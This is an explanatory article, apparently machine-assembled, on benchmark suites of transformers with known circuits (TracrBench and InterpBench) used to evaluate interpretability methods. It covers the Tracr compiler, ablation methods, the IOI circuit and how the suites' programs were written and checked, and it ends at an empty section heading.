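# Benchmark suites of compiled and circuit-planted transformers for evaluating interpretability methods

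## Why interpretability methods need models with known circuits

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal parts compute its answers. Much of this work looks for circuits, the subsets of a model's components and the connections between them that carry out a given task. Researchers have built many algorithms that search for circuits automatically, but these algorithms are hard to check because nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary trained model. Training adjusts millions of weights until the outputs are good, and it leaves no record of which part does what.

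A benchmark suite of models with known circuits avoids this problem. It consists of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) built so that each circuit is known in advance. Anyone can then run a circuit-finding algorithm on these models and compare the circuit it finds with the true one.

Two such suites are public. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 small programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can compute. The Tracr compiler turns each program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 transformers trained by gradient descent, with extra loss terms that push each model to use a chosen circuit. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and 59 of those programs are from TracrBench. The last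 model's circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers found in a real language model.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each token starts out as a vector that encodes the token and its position in the text. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own.

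Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. The first kind, attention heads, moves information between positions. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, then converts the match scores into weights that sum to 1 and determine how much it takes from each position. The head uses these weights to average the values, which contain the information to be moved. It then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

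An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately, so it can transform the information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. A layer with heads h₁, h₂, … and MLP m turns its input x into x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …, and then into x′ + m(x′), ignoring some rescaling.

### From model to graph

Every component adds its output to the same sum, so each component receives the outputs of all components in every earlier layer. Researchers can therefore redraw the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, plus one node for the input and one for the output. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is a term in the second's input.

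GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. With the input and output, that makes 158 nodes. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) gives a count of 32,491 edges. The count is so large because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. A single head in the last layer has 144 nodes before it, each connected to it in three ways, which makes 432 edges.

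Researchers can choose the level of detail at which they define a circuit's nodes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a node could also be a single neuron, or one head at one token position. At any level of detail, a circuit is a subgraph, and the claim that it carries out the task means roughly that the model still does the task when everything else is switched off.

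### Three ways to switch off a node

Switching off a node is complicated because a node always outputs something, and later nodes have come to depend on that output. Three methods for doing this are common, and a toy model shows how they differ.

Suppose a model should return its input, a number x. Node h outputs 10 + x, node k always outputs 5, and the last step computes h + k − 15. The dataset consists of the inputs 1, 2 and 3. On input 1, h is 11 and k is 5, so the model correctly outputs 1.

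An interchange intervention (or resample ablation) runs the model on one input while replacing a node's activation with its value on another input. If the toy model runs on input 1 but h is set to 13, its value on input 3, the output is 13 + 5 − 15 = 3. The output matches the input that h's value came from, which is good evidence that h carries x.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over the dataset. For h, this average is (11 + 12 + 13) / 3 = 12, so the output is 2 for every input.

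Zero ablation sets the activation h to 0. The output is then 0 + 5 − 15 = −10, which the intact model never produces on this dataset.

The methods give clearly different results for node k. It has the same value on every input, so an interchange or a mean ablation changes nothing and the output stays at 1. Zero ablation gives 11 + 0 − 15 = −4, which makes k look important although it contains no information about x. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object to zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild* because zero is an arbitrary value and later nodes may rely on a node's average output as a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead.

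Averages have a milder form of the same fault. If a node only ever outputs 0 or 1, its mean might be 0.5, a value that later nodes never normally receive from it. An interchange intervention avoids this because every value it inserts is one that the node produces on some real input, although the combination of values can still be new to the model. Conmy and colleagues credit the argument against zeros and averages to earlier work by Lawrence Chan and others, but they choose interchange interventions because more interpretability projects had used them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit for circuit research, warn that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

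### The indirect object identification circuit

Before benchmark suites existed, researchers tested circuit-finding algorithms mostly against circuits that people had worked out by hand. The best known is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022.

The task is to finish a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the gap averaged 3.56.

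Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and identified 26 attention heads that together account for most of the model's performance on the task. They sorted these heads into seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and register the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". Name mover heads at the end then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide another route for detecting the repeated name. Negative name mover heads make the correct answer less likely. Backup name mover heads take over the copying if the regular name movers are disabled, but otherwise do little.

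Wang and colleagues measured their circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the full model's performance when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated. The circuit's logit gap came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1, so faithfulness alone cannot pick out the right circuit.

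They therefore added a harder test, completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the whole model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave alike when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst case, one head at a time, found sets where the logit gaps of the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. Redundancy is part of the difficulty. Knocking out all the name mover heads at once lowered the logit gap by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

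The explanation is also incomplete because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs for later work. They concentrated on attention heads, since only heads move information between positions. But when they knocked out the MLP in the first layer, the logit gap changed sign, so the model favored the wrong name.

### The trouble with a hand-made answer key

These gaps don't make the IOI circuit poor research, and "Interpretability in the Wild" reports them openly. They become a problem when others use the circuit as ground truth for evaluating interpretability methods.

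In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal does noticeable damage. They compared it with two older methods on five circuits: three that people had found by hand in language models, including IOI, and two from Tracr. For IOI, they had to turn a diagram of head classes into a list of edges, so they joined every head in one class to every head in the next and added the connections with the MLPs. The resulting list had 1,041 of the model's roughly 32,900 edges.

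Their score was the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the list above a random edge outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With damage measured over the model's whole output distribution, ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI, subnetwork probing (which learns a mask over the nodes) scored 0.82, and HISP (which ranks components by their gradients) scored 0.79. With damage measured by the logit gap between the two names, the order reversed, and HISP scored 0.84, subnetwork probing 0.71, and ACDC 0.59.

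Comparing these results with the hand-made circuits doesn't show which ones to believe. If an algorithm picks an edge that is not in the hand-made circuit, the algorithm may be wrong, or people may have missed that edge. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out some important ones.

Gupta and colleagues tested the reference circuit itself. They performed interchange interventions on GPT-2 small, one node at a time, on 10,000 IOI samples and recorded how often the output was wrong afterwards. The average rate was 0.028 for nodes in the circuit and 0.009 for nodes outside it, but some outside nodes had a larger effect than some inside ones. A quarter of the circuit's nodes had a rate of 0.008 or less, which is also the median for nodes outside the circuit.

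The measure counts every wrong output, and GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in about 0.7% of sentences even without intervention, so much of the 0.009 may be ordinary error. Heads in the circuit with low scores may still contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the computation may be spread out or redundant, which fits what Wang and colleagues saw with the backup heads. Single swaps therefore neither confirm nor refute the circuit's boundary.

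Leaving out the first layer's MLP is harder to justify, because swapping its activation gave a wrong output 99.9% of the time. Gupta and colleagues excluded this node from both averages because Wang and colleagues had not studied it and because they read Conmy and colleagues' list as not counting it as part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues, however, describe their list as including the connections between the MLPs and the circuit's heads. A circuit used as an answer key should at least make clear whether a node with such a large effect belongs to it.

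Later evidence on circuits found by hand is mixed. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small reuses the IOI circuit's core heads on variants of the prompt, with few structural changes, although the original circuit behaved unexpectedly on prompts that also repeat the other name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines a head in Pythia-160M that a published IOI analysis of that model describes as a "previous token" head. In 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This result concerns the head's role, not its membership in the circuit, but both kinds of label come from the same sort of human judgment.

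Researchers still use the IOI circuit. Of the 13 circuit-finding algorithms in Seth and colleagues' July 2026 toolkit, seven had been validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

### What a suite supplies

A suite replaces the hand-made answer key with one that follows from how a model was produced. For each model, InterpBench provides the trained weights, a description of the architecture, the training settings, and a list of the edges in the ground-truth circuit (the one the suite gives as the correct answer). Nearly every task is a short program, so users can sample as many inputs as they like and compute the correct output for each. TracrBench pairs every RASP program with its compiled transformer, in a format that loads into TransformerLens, a standard interpretability library.

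Evaluation needs more than one such model because an algorithm can do well on one task and badly on the next, as Conmy and colleagues showed with five circuits. Even with five, it is hard to tell whether a method is better or scored higher by chance. ACDC and subnetwork probing performed similarly in their comparison, but Gupta and colleagues found a clear difference between the two on 16 InterpBench models.

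Obtaining many known circuits takes a lot of work, though. Identifying the IOI circuit, which covers one task in one model, took a research team a whole paper. Compiling a program is far quicker, but someone must first write the program. Thurnherr and Scheurer describe this as slow work with a steep learning curve, because even familiar algorithms must be written in an unfamiliar form in RASP. Compiled weights are also mostly zeros, unlike those of a trained network, which is why Gupta and colleagues trained models to implement the same circuits.

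## How Tracr turns a RASP program into transformer weights

RASP is short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* to describe what a transformer can compute without specifying its weights. They matched each RASP operation to a part of a transformer, which gave the number of layers and heads a program needs, but they did not cover how to set the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) added a compiler that produces the weights.

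### The operations of RASP

A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. The positions are called indices and start at 0. From these, the program builds new sequences of the same length, using only five operations, until it reaches the output.

| Operation | What it does | Example | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | applies a function to each entry of a sequence | 3 × [0, 1, 2] = [0, 3, 6] | MLP |
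| SequenceMap | combines two sequences entry by entry | [1, 2, 3] + [4, 5, 6] = [5, 7, 9] | MLP |
| Select | marks which positions each position reads from | each position selects itself and all earlier ones | a head's attention weights |
| Aggregate | averages a sequence over the selected positions | 10, 20, 30 averaged over the first two = 15 | the values that the head moves |
| SelectorWidth | counts the selected positions | occurrences of each letter of "hello" = [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] | a head followed by an MLP |

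In RASP, only Select and Aggregate move information between positions, just as only attention does in a transformer. Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, such as "the key equals the query". It tests the condition on every key-query pair and produces a table of true and false values, called a selector, with one row for each query.

SelectorWidth counts selected positions, but an attention head can only compute averages because its attention weights always sum to 1. Tracr therefore requires a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the front of every input. The head attends equally to the BOS token and the w selected positions, so the BOS token gets a weight of 1/(1 + w). The head outputs this weight, x, and the next MLP computes 1/x − 1, which equals w.

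Weiss and colleagues tested whether RASP predicts the size of transformer that a task requires. They worked out how many layers and heads each of their programs needed, then trained transformers of that size on the same tasks. Most reached an accuracy of at least 99.5%. Smaller models often did much worse. With one layer fewer, average accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1%.

Sorting was an exception, since accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.0% without the second layer. The smaller model seemed to have learned a different algorithm, which counts how often each token occurs and uses the counts to work out the sorted order. A RASP program therefore shows one way a transformer can do a task, but a model trained on that task may do it another way. Compiling the program into weights removes the doubt about which algorithm the model uses.

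### A program for the running fraction of "x"

The main example in Lindner and colleagues' paper is frac_prevs, which is also case 3 in InterpBench. At each position, it gives the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is a Map that turns each "x" into 1 and every other token into 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions. On the input "x a x x", the values are:

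| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The second line is necessary because RASP normally lets a position read from the whole input, including later tokens. Attention heads in models like GPT-2 can attend only to the current and earlier tokens. Tracr can also build this restriction into the compiled model, so that the program doesn't have to impose it.

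### From the program to a layout

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of the dependencies between its operations. In frac_prevs, is_x depends on the tokens, the selector depends on the positions, and the final average depends on both is_x and the selector.

The compiler then works out which values each sequence could contain, which it can do because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. Tracr stores each variable in the residual stream in one of two ways. A categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value, with the current value's direction set to 1 and the others set to 0. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and its value is the coordinate along that direction.

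Next, Tracr translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head, and assigns these components to layers so that each comes after everything it depends on. The head that computes frac_prevs depends on the MLP that computes is_x. Attention comes before the MLP in every transformer layer, so these two components cannot share a layer. The compiled model therefore has two layers, with the MLP for is_x in the first and the head for frac_prevs in the second. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP are unused and output zero.

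Finding the smallest possible layout is a hard optimisation problem, so Tracr uses rules of thumb that give a correct order but sometimes more layers than necessary.

Tracr then gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all others. The frac_prevs model in Lindner and colleagues' paper has 14 directions. Twelve hold the input: one for each token in the vocabulary (including special tokens such as BOS), one for each position, and one that always holds the value 1, which components can use as a constant. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

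Finally, Tracr merges components that run in parallel in the same layer and writes out the weight matrices in standard transformer form.

### What the weights do

The MLP in the first layer adds 1 to the is_x direction wherever the direction for the token "x" is 1, and adds nothing elsewhere. More generally, an MLP with categorical inputs and outputs works as a lookup table. For numerical inputs and outputs, the MLP's first matrix sorts the input into narrow ranges and the second gives an output for each range, so the result is an approximation.

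The head in the second layer turns a table of true and false values into attention weights. Tracr builds a matrix that gives a match score of 1 to each selected pair of positions and 0 to every other pair. The BOS token gets a score of 1/2. Tracr then multiplies all scores by 100 and applies softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to its scaled score.

At position 2 of "x a x x", the first three tokens are selected and score 100 each. The last "x" scores 0 and the BOS token scores 50. Each selected token therefore gets the weight

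e¹⁰⁰ / (3e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + e⁰),

which equals 1/3 to more than 20 decimal places. The head averages the is_x values 1, 0 and 1 with these weights and adds the result, 2/3, to the frac_prevs direction. The output step reads the answer from there.

The BOS token has no noticeable effect in this example, but it matters when a selector picks no tokens. RASP then returns a default value such as 0. In a real head the attention weights must still sum to 1, so without the BOS token the head would spread its attention evenly over all the unselected tokens. The BOS token's score of 50 far exceeds their scores of 0, so it receives all the attention instead.

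### Reading off the circuit

Because each variable has its own directions, a component's weights show exactly which variables it reads and writes, and these connections give the circuit. In frac_prevs, the first-layer MLP reads the tokens from the input. The second-layer head uses the positions from the input to compute where to attend, and averages the values of is_x that it reads from the MLP. The output reads frac_prevs from the head.

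The circuit has four edges: input to MLP, input to head, MLP to head, and head to output. If each layer has one head, the model has six nodes (the input, two heads, two MLPs and the output) and 15 possible edges, so the other 11 lie outside the circuit.

AgenticInterpBench, a 2026 dataset on Hugging Face, describes the role of each component in 84 InterpBench circuits. It lists the same two components for the trained version of frac_prevs, labeling the first-layer MLP an "indicator" of "x" and a second-layer head an "aggregator" over earlier positions.

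Larger programs can reuse smaller ones. The program pair_balance calls frac_prevs once for opening parentheses and once for closing ones, then subtracts the second fraction from the first with a SequenceMap. Its compiled model has no more layers than the compiled model of frac_prevs. The first MLP marks both kinds of parenthesis, the second attention layer computes both fractions in parallel, and the second MLP, which is unused in the frac_prevs model, subtracts one from the other.

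### What the compiler rejects

Tracr accepts only part of RASP. It mainly excludes selectors joined by "and" or "or", such as "select positions that hold the same token or come first", because an attention head has no general way to compute them.

Adding the scores of two selectors works for "and" but not for "or". Suppose each selector gives a score of 1 to the positions it picks. Positions that satisfy both conditions then score 2, those that satisfy one score 1, and the rest score 0. Multiplying by 100 gives 200, 100 and 0. For "and", the positions with 200 correctly take practically all the attention, and if there are none, BOS takes it with a score of 150. For "or", all positions with 100 or 200 should get equal weight, but any with 200 again take practically all of it. Lindner and colleagues proved that, apart from some special cases, no other choice of matrix works for "or" when the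 two selectors use separate variables.

A programmer can avoid the problem by first combining variables into pairs, so that a single selector can compare the pairs. But this uses many directions, since two variables with 10 possible values each need 100 for their pairs. It also requires extra MLPs, and a selector in the program would then no longer correspond to just one head in the model. For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate the pairing.

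Often a simpler rewrite is enough. Weiss and colleagues' program for sorting numbers uses an "or" to handle ties. Lindner and colleagues instead add to each number a small multiple of its position, so that no two are equal. Changes like this let them compile programs for all the tasks in Weiss and colleagues' paper.

Other restrictions come from the two ways of storing variables:

- The keys and queries of a selector must be categorical, because the matrix of match scores needs an entry for each pair of values.
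- A head can move a categorical variable only if it attends to one position at a time. The average of "a" and "c" is not a token.
- A head can average a numerical variable, but the released code supports this only for sequences of 0s and 1s, such as is_x.

Some unsupported programs still compile, but the resulting model gives wrong answers without warning. Tracr includes a validator to catch these programs, but it may not catch them all. In the issue *RASP validator fails for some programs* on the project's tracker, langosco describes a running-sum program, which averages arbitrary numbers, as a probable validator failure. The repository has been read-only since April 2025, so users have to check for such errors themselves by comparing the compiled model's outputs with the program's.

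### What RASP cannot express

A RASP program cannot repeat a step until some condition is met, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP is therefore not Turing-complete, meaning it cannot express every algorithm that an ordinary programming language can. A later language and compiler, *ALTA*, adds loops by compiling to Universal Transformers, a variant that can apply the same layer repeatedly.

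RASP also has no way to make an answer more or less likely, because a program returns one output for each position, while a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The IOI circuit depends on adjusting these probabilities, and Gupta and colleagues wrote their simplified version of it by hand instead of compiling it.

Attention in RASP either selects a position or does not, and it weights all selected positions equally. A trained head can weight positions unequally, for example giving one 0.6 and another 0.3. Lindner and colleagues note that the lack of such patterns limits which algorithms RASP can implement.

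### How compiled models differ from trained ones

A compiled component reads and writes only the few directions its operation needs, so nearly all its weights are zero. Most activations are also zero. In a trained model, gradient descent changes practically every weight, and even the components that matter least for a task output something.

Each variable also has its own directions in the residual stream and keeps them through the whole model, even if only one component uses it. In frac_prevs, only the second layer's head needs is_x, but is_x keeps its own direction from the input to the output. A compiled model therefore has no superposition, the overlap between feature directions that probably lets trained models store more features than they have dimensions.

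Tracr's directions also line up with the coordinates of the residual stream, so anyone can read the variables from the activations. An interpretability tool that relies on this alignment could look better than it is. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the coordinates to hide the variables, and treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

Compiled models also leave out layer normalisation, the step in most transformers that rescales the residual stream before each component uses it. Rescaling would change the values of Tracr's numerical variables, because Tracr stores a fraction like 2/3 as the length of a vector.

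Compiled models are small. Gupta and colleagues report that these models usually have only one or two heads per layer, which leaves few heads for a circuit-finding method to rule out. They gave their own trained models up to four heads per layer so that some heads could lie outside the circuit.

### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They added a single matrix W, which maps the original D dimensions to a smaller number d. The model multiplies each component's output by W before adding it to the residual stream, and multiplies by the transpose of W to map back to D dimensions when a component reads from the stream.

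They then trained W by gradient descent and kept all other weights fixed. The loss had two parts with equal weight:

loss = (error in the final output) + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ is the output of the same layer in the compressed model. The second part penalises a compressed model that reaches the right answer by different intermediate steps.

Compressing the frac_prevs model from 14 dimensions to 6 caused practically no loss of accuracy, but performance suffered below 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, W mostly gave separate dimensions to the variables that the task needs (the token "x", is_x and frac_prevs). It dropped the directions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", since the program only checks whether a token is "x".

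The directions for positions overlapped. This does little harm because each place in the sequence has only one position, so two of these directions are never active at once. Earlier research on superposition in very small networks had also found overlapping directions for features that rarely occur together. Lindner and colleagues found that is_x and the token "x" partly shared a direction, apparently because they carry almost the same information, and they describe this result as new.

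They could recognise these patterns only because they already knew what every direction meant. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, did not single out the variables the task needs.

Compression can change the algorithm, however. Lindner and colleagues also compressed a program that sorts distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller, which gives its place in the sorted order. A second head then moves the number there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. The difference came from the variable for the target place. The original stored it as a category, with one direction for each place, while the compressed model seemed to store it as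 a number along a single direction.

This happened even though training could change only W and the loss penalised differences at every layer. The program's description of the variables then no longer exactly matched the model, which defeats the purpose of compiling the program.

Even when compression preserves the algorithm, components that are completely zero remain because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, the method doesn't change the model's structure. In frac_prevs, the first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP output zero before compression, and they still do afterward because W times zero is zero. An interchange intervention on either one replaces zero with zero, so a circuit-finding method can easily rule it out.

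## How the programs in the suites were written and checked

Tracr compiles programs automatically, so most of the work in building a suite is writing them. For TracrBench, Thurnherr and Scheurer had a language model write as many as it could and wrote the rest themselves. Gupta and colleagues also used a language model for InterpBench, and took about two thirds of their programs from TracrBench. A separate project generated its programs at random, because training a network to turn compiled weights back into code required more programs than anyone could write.

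### How TracrBench got its 121 programs

To build a list of tasks, Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to suggest simple algorithms that turn one sequence into another, and picked suitable ones by hand. They took others from *Opening the AI Black Box*, a 2024 paper by Michaud and colleagues on extracting programs from trained networks. The final list has 121 tasks, including doubling each number in a sequence and swapping its largest and smallest numbers.

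Thurnherr and Scheurer then asked GPT-4 (0125-preview), which they considered the strongest model at the time, to write a RASP program for each task. It got 49 right, and they wrote the other 72 by hand.

Their prompt included an explanation of the five RASP operations, parts of Tracr's source code, and a description of the task with at least one example input and output. It also included instructions to restate the task, plan the program and check the plan before writing any code, and to avoid things that Tracr cannot compile, such as averaging over several positions.

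The prompt includes a worked example, a program that finds the largest number in a sequence. A Python program would go through the list and store the largest number so far. RASP handles all positions at once, so the program counts, for each number, how many numbers in the sequence are no larger than it. For the sequence 3, 7, 5, the counts are 1, 3 and 2. Only the largest number has a count equal to the length of the sequence. The program selects the position with that count and copies its number to every position.

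### The five checks

Thurnherr and Scheurer accepted a program only if it passed five checks.

The first check runs the program as RASP code to catch code that Python cannot execute, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. The worked example in the prompt would fail this check. To get the length of the sequence, it applies Python's length function to each number, and a single number has no length.

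The second check compares the program's output with that of a Python function Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote for the same task. It uses 1,000 random inputs, each with 1 to 10 elements, and catches programs that run but compute the wrong thing. For example, a program meant to find the largest number might count, for each number, only the strictly smaller ones. For the list 3, 7, 5, the counts would be 0, 2 and 1. None equals the list's length of 3, so the program would select nothing.

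The third check runs Tracr's validator, which is meant to catch programs that Tracr doesn't support. For example, one TracrBench task is to replace every number with the average of the first and last numbers. A program could select both positions and average them with one Aggregate. If the sequence starts with 1 and ends with 5, RASP gives the right answer, 3. But if the compiled transformer stores numbers as categories, its attention head outputs a vector halfway between the directions for 1 and 5, which is unrelated to the direction for 3. A program that fetches the two numbers separately and averages them with a SequenceMap avoids this problem.

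The fourth check compiles the program into weights. Compilation can fail even if the program ran without errors on all 1,000 inputs. Lindner and colleagues note that Tracr's list of a variable's possible values can include some that never occur. For example, if a program divides by the sequence length and Tracr's list includes 0, the compiler will try to divide by 0 and stop with an error, even though no input has length 0.

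The fifth check runs the compiled transformer on the same 1,000 inputs and compares its output with the program's. It catches programs that the validator wrongly accepts, such as the running-sum program that langosco reported.

Thurnherr and Scheurer also went through GPT-4's programs by hand, but mistakes can still get through if the Python function shares them. For example, the prime-number program printed in their paper's appendix classifies 4 as prime. It tries divisors from 2 up to, but not including, half the number, so it tries none for 4. The second check will miss this error if the Python function uses the same test.

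This mistake hardly affects the evaluation of circuit-finding methods, because a Map on the input tokens compiles to a single MLP whatever function it applies. The ground-truth circuit is therefore the same with or without the mistake. The mistake matters more for methods that describe what a component does, because "tests whether a number is prime" would be a slightly wrong description of this MLP.

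### Language models as RASP programmers in 2024

Thurnherr and Scheurer also used their tasks to measure how well language models write RASP. They set aside 20 of the finished programs as examples for the prompt and tested models on the other 101 tasks. Each model had up to five tries at a task, starting from scratch each time, and the task counted as solved if any try passed all five checks.

GPT-4 Turbo solved the most tasks, 57 of 101 (56%). Claude 3 Opus solved 46% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45%. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better when the prompt included finished programs as examples.

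GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 96% of the same tasks when asked for ordinary Python functions, so its trouble was mostly with RASP and not with understanding the tasks. Thurnherr and Scheurer suggest that the models had seen little RASP in their training data. The comparison is not quite even, though, because a Python function only has to give the right output, while a RASP program also has to compile into a working transformer.

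The successes were mostly on easy tasks. To take this into account, Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by the number of RASP functions in its program, including each use of the input tokens and the positions. The difficulty-weighted score is then

score = (RASP functions in the solved programs) / (RASP functions in all the programs).

Suppose three tasks have programs with 4, 6 and 30 functions. A model that solves only the first two solves 67% of the tasks but scores (4 + 6) / 40 = 0.25.

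GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.31. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.29, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.27, and Claude 3 Opus 0.23. GPT-4 Turbo's score and pass rate imply that the programs it failed to write had, on average, about three times as many functions as those it got right. Opus solved slightly more tasks than Sonnet but scored lower, so Sonnet must have solved harder ones.

Thurnherr and Scheurer count functions instead of lines because many lines in a RASP program can be ordinary Python. The program for prime numbers has seven lines but only two RASP functions, the Map and the input tokens. The count is still a rough measure of difficulty, since it depends on how someone wrote the program, and a shorter solution may exist.

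All the models in this test date from the first half of 2024 and are now several generations old. Thurnherr and Scheurer expected language models to get better at RASP. There seems to be no newer published test of models writing RASP from descriptions, so it is unclear how well current models would do.

Researchers still write some RASP programs by hand. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and the other two count to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva wanted several algorithms for one task because they were testing a way to tell whether two models use the same algorithm. Checks like TracrBench's wouldn't help with this because they compare only outputs, which should be the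 same for all six programs.

### Where InterpBench's programs came from

InterpBench includes 59 programs from TracrBench and 26 others that Gupta and colleagues report generating by giving GPT-4 a prompt with a few examples. The 16 models in their main evaluation are all based on these 26 programs. After this evaluation, they added the other 10 models from that group and all 59 based on TracrBench.

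The 26 entries seem to come from only 24 different programs. Case 19, which removes consecutive duplicates, appears among both the 16 evaluated models and the 10 later ones. Case 39 is a version of case 3, frac_prevs, for longer inputs. Case 3 comes from Lindner and colleagues rather than GPT-4.

A program that doesn't quite match its description is only a limited problem for InterpBench, because Gupta and colleagues got the correct outputs for training by running the compiled transformer on each input. The trained model therefore learns what the program does, even if the description is wrong. Anyone who tests a model against its written description could still find errors that come from the program and not from training.

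### Generating programs at random

Both suites have far too few programs to train a neural network on. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) wanted to train a network to recover a RASP program from the weights of its compiled transformer, so they generated and compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines each.

Their generator keeps a pool of variables, which at first contains only the input tokens and the positions. At each step, it picks one of the five RASP operations at random, applies it to suitable variables from the pool, and adds the result to the pool. Operations that are common in hand-written programs are more likely to be picked.

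Once the pool is large enough, the generator starts removing variables after using them. Since most operations take two variables and produce one, the pool shrinks until a single variable is left, which is the program's output.

A small made-up example shows the kind of program that can result:

```
a = tokens + 1
s = select(indices, a, ==)
b = aggregate(s, tokens)
c = indices + a
d = b * c
```

The first two lines enlarge the pool to four variables: the tokens, the positions, a and s. The third line uses up s and the tokens, the fourth uses up the positions and a, and the fifth combines the remaining two. The program is valid and outputs 2, 0, 4 on the input 1, 0, 1, but it has no obvious purpose.

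Thurnherr and Riesen then discarded programs that made the compiler fail, and others that the validator rejected because they averaged over several positions in a way that Tracr doesn't support. They also dropped programs with more than 15 lines or more than two SequenceMaps. Several SequenceMaps could raise the compile time from under a second to several minutes, probably because a SequenceMap on categorical variables needs an entry for every pair of input values.

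The variety of the programs was tested by running 10,000 of them on 1,000 inputs. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, but only about 5% had duplicate code, so the set contains many different ways of computing the same thing.

### Why TracrBench does not use random programs

Thurnherr and Scheurer decided against generating programs randomly, which would have saved them a lot of work, because random programs are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. This criticism also applies to the data Thurnherr produced with Riesen. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that a person can need several minutes to work out what one of their short programs does.

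How much it matters whether a program makes sense depends on what the model is for. A circuit-finding method only has to identify the right edges, and Tracr produces a known circuit for any program it can compile, even a meaningless one. But if people have to judge an explanation of the model, they should be able to understand the algorithm.

Random programs can also contain steps that never change the output, such as taking the absolute value of a count. The compiled circuit may include these steps, in which case a method that correctly finds that they make no difference would lose points for leaving them out. The high share of programs with identical outputs suggests that such steps may be common, although two programs can agree for other reasons.

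*The Shape of a Program* (2026) presents a method for inferring programs from examples of their behavior, with RASP as one of three test languages. To test whether the method finds shorter programs than those it learned from, the researchers rewrote half of the programs with extra steps that don't change the output. These steps made up about a fifth of all the code. A benchmark of known circuits needs to avoid such steps, because every step in its answer key should affect the output.

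### Turning weights back into programs

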